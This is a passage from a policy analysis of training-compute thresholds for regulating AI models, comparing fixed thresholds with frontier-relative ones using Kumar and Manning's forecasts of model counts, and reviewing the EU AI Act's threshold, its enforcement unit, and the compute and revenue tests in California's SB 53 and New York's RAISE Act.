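A halt in the growth of the largest training run would not have refuted the forecast by now. If that run had stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP throughout 2026 and Kumar and Manning's other assumptions had held, the year would have added about 25 models above 10^25 FLOP instead of 32, and about 10 above 10^26 instead of 17. Adding these to their medians for 2025 gives 70 and 17 models at the end of 2026, both inside the 90% intervals. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would be less accurate, because each year without growth in the largest run would put the actual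 counts further below the predicted ones.

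## Fixed or frontier-relative thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising because the largest training runs move further past it. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will exceed thresholds that move with those runs. What they call frontier-connected thresholds cover models whose training compute is within a set distance of the largest training run to date.

### How a moving threshold would work

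In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model. Any model that a developer trains in the next three months must meet extra reporting or transparency requirements if it is within one order of magnitude of that model or exceeds it.

If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months is 5 × 10^25. The rule covers a new model at 10^26 but not one at 2 × 10^25, even though the second is above the European threshold. If someone trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP during those months, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 for the next period, and another model at 10^26 would be exempt. The example does not specify whether the first model at 10^26 would keep its obligations.

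Kumar and Manning ran the forecast for three distances. The table gives the median number of new models each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3) | 6 [3–14] | 7 [2–16] | 8 [3–15] | 8 [3–17] |
| 1 order of magnitude (a factor of 10) | 14 [7–25] | 15 [6–29] | 16 [7–31] | 15 [7–35] |
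| 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 32) | 20 [12–39] | 22 [11–46] | 24 [11–50] | 23 [11–55] |

Over the same four years, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 a year to 48.

### Why the forecast count stays level

The count in 2028 is about the same as in 2025, however fast the industry grows, because total compute does not appear in the formula and Kumar and Manning draw the largest model share (LMS) and k from the same ranges every year. The formula gives 2.3 ÷ LMS models per order of magnitude. At the median LMS of 0.16, that is about 7, 15 and 22 models for the three distances, almost exactly the medians in the table.

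The LMS also accounts for most of the interval's width. Nine in ten of its simulated values lie between about 0.07 and 0.37. The formula gives 34 models at the lower value and 6 at the higher, which is close to the 2028 forecast interval of 7 to 35.

The forecast therefore depends on AI training staying as concentrated as it is assumed to be in 2025, and is not evidence that it will. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scale, so they chose a distribution that favours low values of the LMS. But they used the same distribution for all four years instead of letting the LMS fall over time. If new competitors kept arriving and the LMS fell from 0.16 to 0.08 by 2028, the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run would double to about 29.

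The count varied much more in the past than the medians suggest. The dataset has 7 models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Changes in the largest model's share of training compute explain part of this. The formula gives 5 models for 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46% of the recorded compute, and 15 for 2022, when Google's Minerva used 15%. Still, these counts would have been far easier for a regulator to plan for than the number of models above 10^23 FLOP, which rose from 2 to 54 over the same period.

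A single very large training run can also raise a frontier-relative threshold sharply. At the end of 2024, a threshold one order of magnitude below Gemini Ultra would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European figure. xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it more than ninefold at the next update, so a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have gone from well above the threshold to below it.

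### What Kumar and Manning recommend

Kumar and Manning write that a constant number of models "may be a desirable property" for the bodies that enforce the rules. They add that a fixed threshold makes more sense if a model's risk comes partly from the absolute amount of compute used to train it, while a relative threshold makes more sense if the risk depends on how close the model is to the frontier. They do not settle the question or endorse relative thresholds.

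Their advice to governments is more general. A government can lighten the duties for less risky models while building the capacity to deal with a growing number of them, or it can exclude some models from the rules, for example by moving the threshold.

### Workload and older models

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the most detailed argument for raising the threshold. (Lennart Heim is a co-author, and his earlier paper with Koessler has nearly the same title.) It argues that compute is best used to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has a limited number of people who can evaluate a model properly. Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16 models within one order of magnitude falls in the middle of that range.

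Erben and colleagues also think that the 10^25 threshold covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Society adapts too, for example by learning to recognise a new kind of fraud or using newer AI systems to defend against older ones, so a model that was risky at its release may no longer be risky a few years later. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about workload from its own forecast. It wrote that regulators would need either more capacity or a switch from a fixed threshold to a dynamic one, and it left the choice to policymakers.

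Even so, Erben and colleagues do not recommend an automatic formula. They considered setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known run, but found that developers could not plan, because the threshold might move while they were training a model. Leading companies could also time or shape their disclosures to influence it, and the formula would not account for improvements in algorithms. Erben and colleagues instead suggest raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with a permanent expert body following developments between reviews.

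A single tenfold increase in the threshold would delay growth in the number of covered models by only about two years, so the reviews matter more than the new number. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 47 above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2027.

### Dangerous capabilities don't expire

The main objection to a threshold that rises with the frontier is that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. The forecast implies that the largest training run in 2028 will use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer could then train a model with nearly four times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, without being subject to the rule.

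Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, which compounds to a factor of 6 to 150 over three years. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in 2028 might therefore match one that would have needed 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Even a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time, and a rising one does so faster.

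In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a compute threshold could fall over time for this reason. A formula would lower it as new models did better on standard benchmarks, much as some sums in American law are adjusted for inflation. They offered this as one of several options, none of which they considered fully satisfactory. Lowering the threshold would also add to the regulator's workload, since Kumar and Manning's count of models above it would rise both as models used more compute and as the threshold fell.

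Anderljung and colleagues also discuss a relative definition, which would cover models expected to be more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. As regulators tested more models and found them safe, the rule would cover a narrower range of models. This seems a sounder basis than the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning use, because the threshold would rise only after someone had evidence that the models below it were safe, rather than whenever a company spent more.

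Models are hard to compare before training. A new model might be trained with less compute than a known-safe one but with a better algorithm or better data, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that this difference alone could make it risky. A regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell a trivial change from a dangerous one.

Erben and colleagues told the Commission that the choice depends on the regulator's purpose. A regulator may want to examine the newest models to learn what is coming, or to cover every model with a certain level of capability. A relative threshold suits the first aim but works poorly for the second, because the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

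### Secrecy about the largest run

A developer needs to know only its own training compute to apply a fixed threshold, but to apply a relative one it also needs to know the size of its competitors' largest training run. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years.

If the regulator collected the figures in confidence and published only the resulting threshold, anyone could still multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leading company's run. Rounding the threshold or publishing it late would help, but would also make it less accurate.

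Reporting errors would also affect more developers under a frontier-relative threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime can independently check, by technical means, the training compute that developers report. A false report affects only one model's status under a fixed threshold, but if the threshold depends on the largest run, a false report about that run shifts the threshold that determines every other developer's obligations.

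### What training compute misses

Some risks come from models far below any threshold under discussion. Puri (2026) analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models in *Small models, big threats* and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Most were feasible on consumer hardware, and ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for all of them.

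Puri argues that lowering compute limits to stop these campaigns would not work, because ordinary research and business tasks, such as predicting protein structures or filtering spam, need more computing than the attacks do. The study measures model size and the cost of running models, not training compute, and developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks. It also deals with fraud and manipulation, not the catastrophic risks that the thresholds mainly address. The study is a good reason for other rules on small models, but it provides little evidence on whether a threshold for large ones should move.

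Inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers, is a more direct challenge. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. Citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it also lists ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

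This weakens both kinds of threshold in different ways. If companies put their money into inference and the largest training run stops growing, a relative threshold stops rising too, while models continue to improve. A relative threshold is attractive because the number of models above it stays stable, but that number would start to rise as more developers caught up with the largest run.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for training compute. The boundary is expected to move as the technology and its uses change. This approach avoids the problem of inference, but a regulator would have to assess a model's capabilities before knowing whether the rule applied.

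### From the number of models to the number regulated

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds, not how many will be regulated, partly because it was still unclear what the European law would cover when they wrote. The European Commission settled much of this in its July 2025 guidelines.

The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Large image and video generators would therefore usually count, but a model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, would not.

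A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Very few companies will make changes on that scale. Kumar and Manning's example was a company adding software scaffolding around a model, which takes no training compute. Their main reason for thinking the forecast might understate the number of regulated models is now much weaker.

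The exception for models released only outside the EU may be narrower than it sounds. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists several ways to place a model on the European market, including through an online interface, a download repository, a cloud service or another product. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its model could be subject to the EU's rules even without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

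According to Orrick, a provider that contests its model's classification bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold along with other evidence about its capabilities. Challenges would presumably be most likely to succeed for models slightly above 10^25 FLOP and well behind the frontier. There could be dozens of those by 2028, so challenges might considerably reduce the number of regulated models, but the Commission would have to spend staff time on each challenge.

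### The European threshold since April 2025

The AI Act's legal test is already partly relative. The compute threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

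Pressure to use this power began early. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns about AI's risks, was among the experts who favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

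Progress after that was slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to a change two months later, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 since then.

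Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 with a model evaluation unit of 36 people. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the threshold, or about two for each member of the unit. If the unit stayed the same size, there would be between four and five models per member by the end of 2028. A threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run would give the same unit about 15 new models a year.

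### California and New York

American states have kept a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations but added a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer towards the threshold. Every developer of a model above it has some duties, but the heavier ones, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

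Under the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test.

The earlier cost test would have acted as a slowly rising threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar test, also set at $100 million, in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 FLOP would cost about that much. If computing gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, $100 million would buy nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP by 2028. Kumar and Manning assume that AI computing grows much faster than this, roughly fourfold each year.

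A revenue test limits the number of companies with the heavier duties rather than the number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 could include many from smaller developers, which would have only the lighter duties. Kumar and Manning similarly suggested making requirements more proportionate, but they proposed sorting models by risk. The states sort developers by revenue, so a small company would have the lighter duties even if its model were dangerous.

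*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. California's law has no automatic increase. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.
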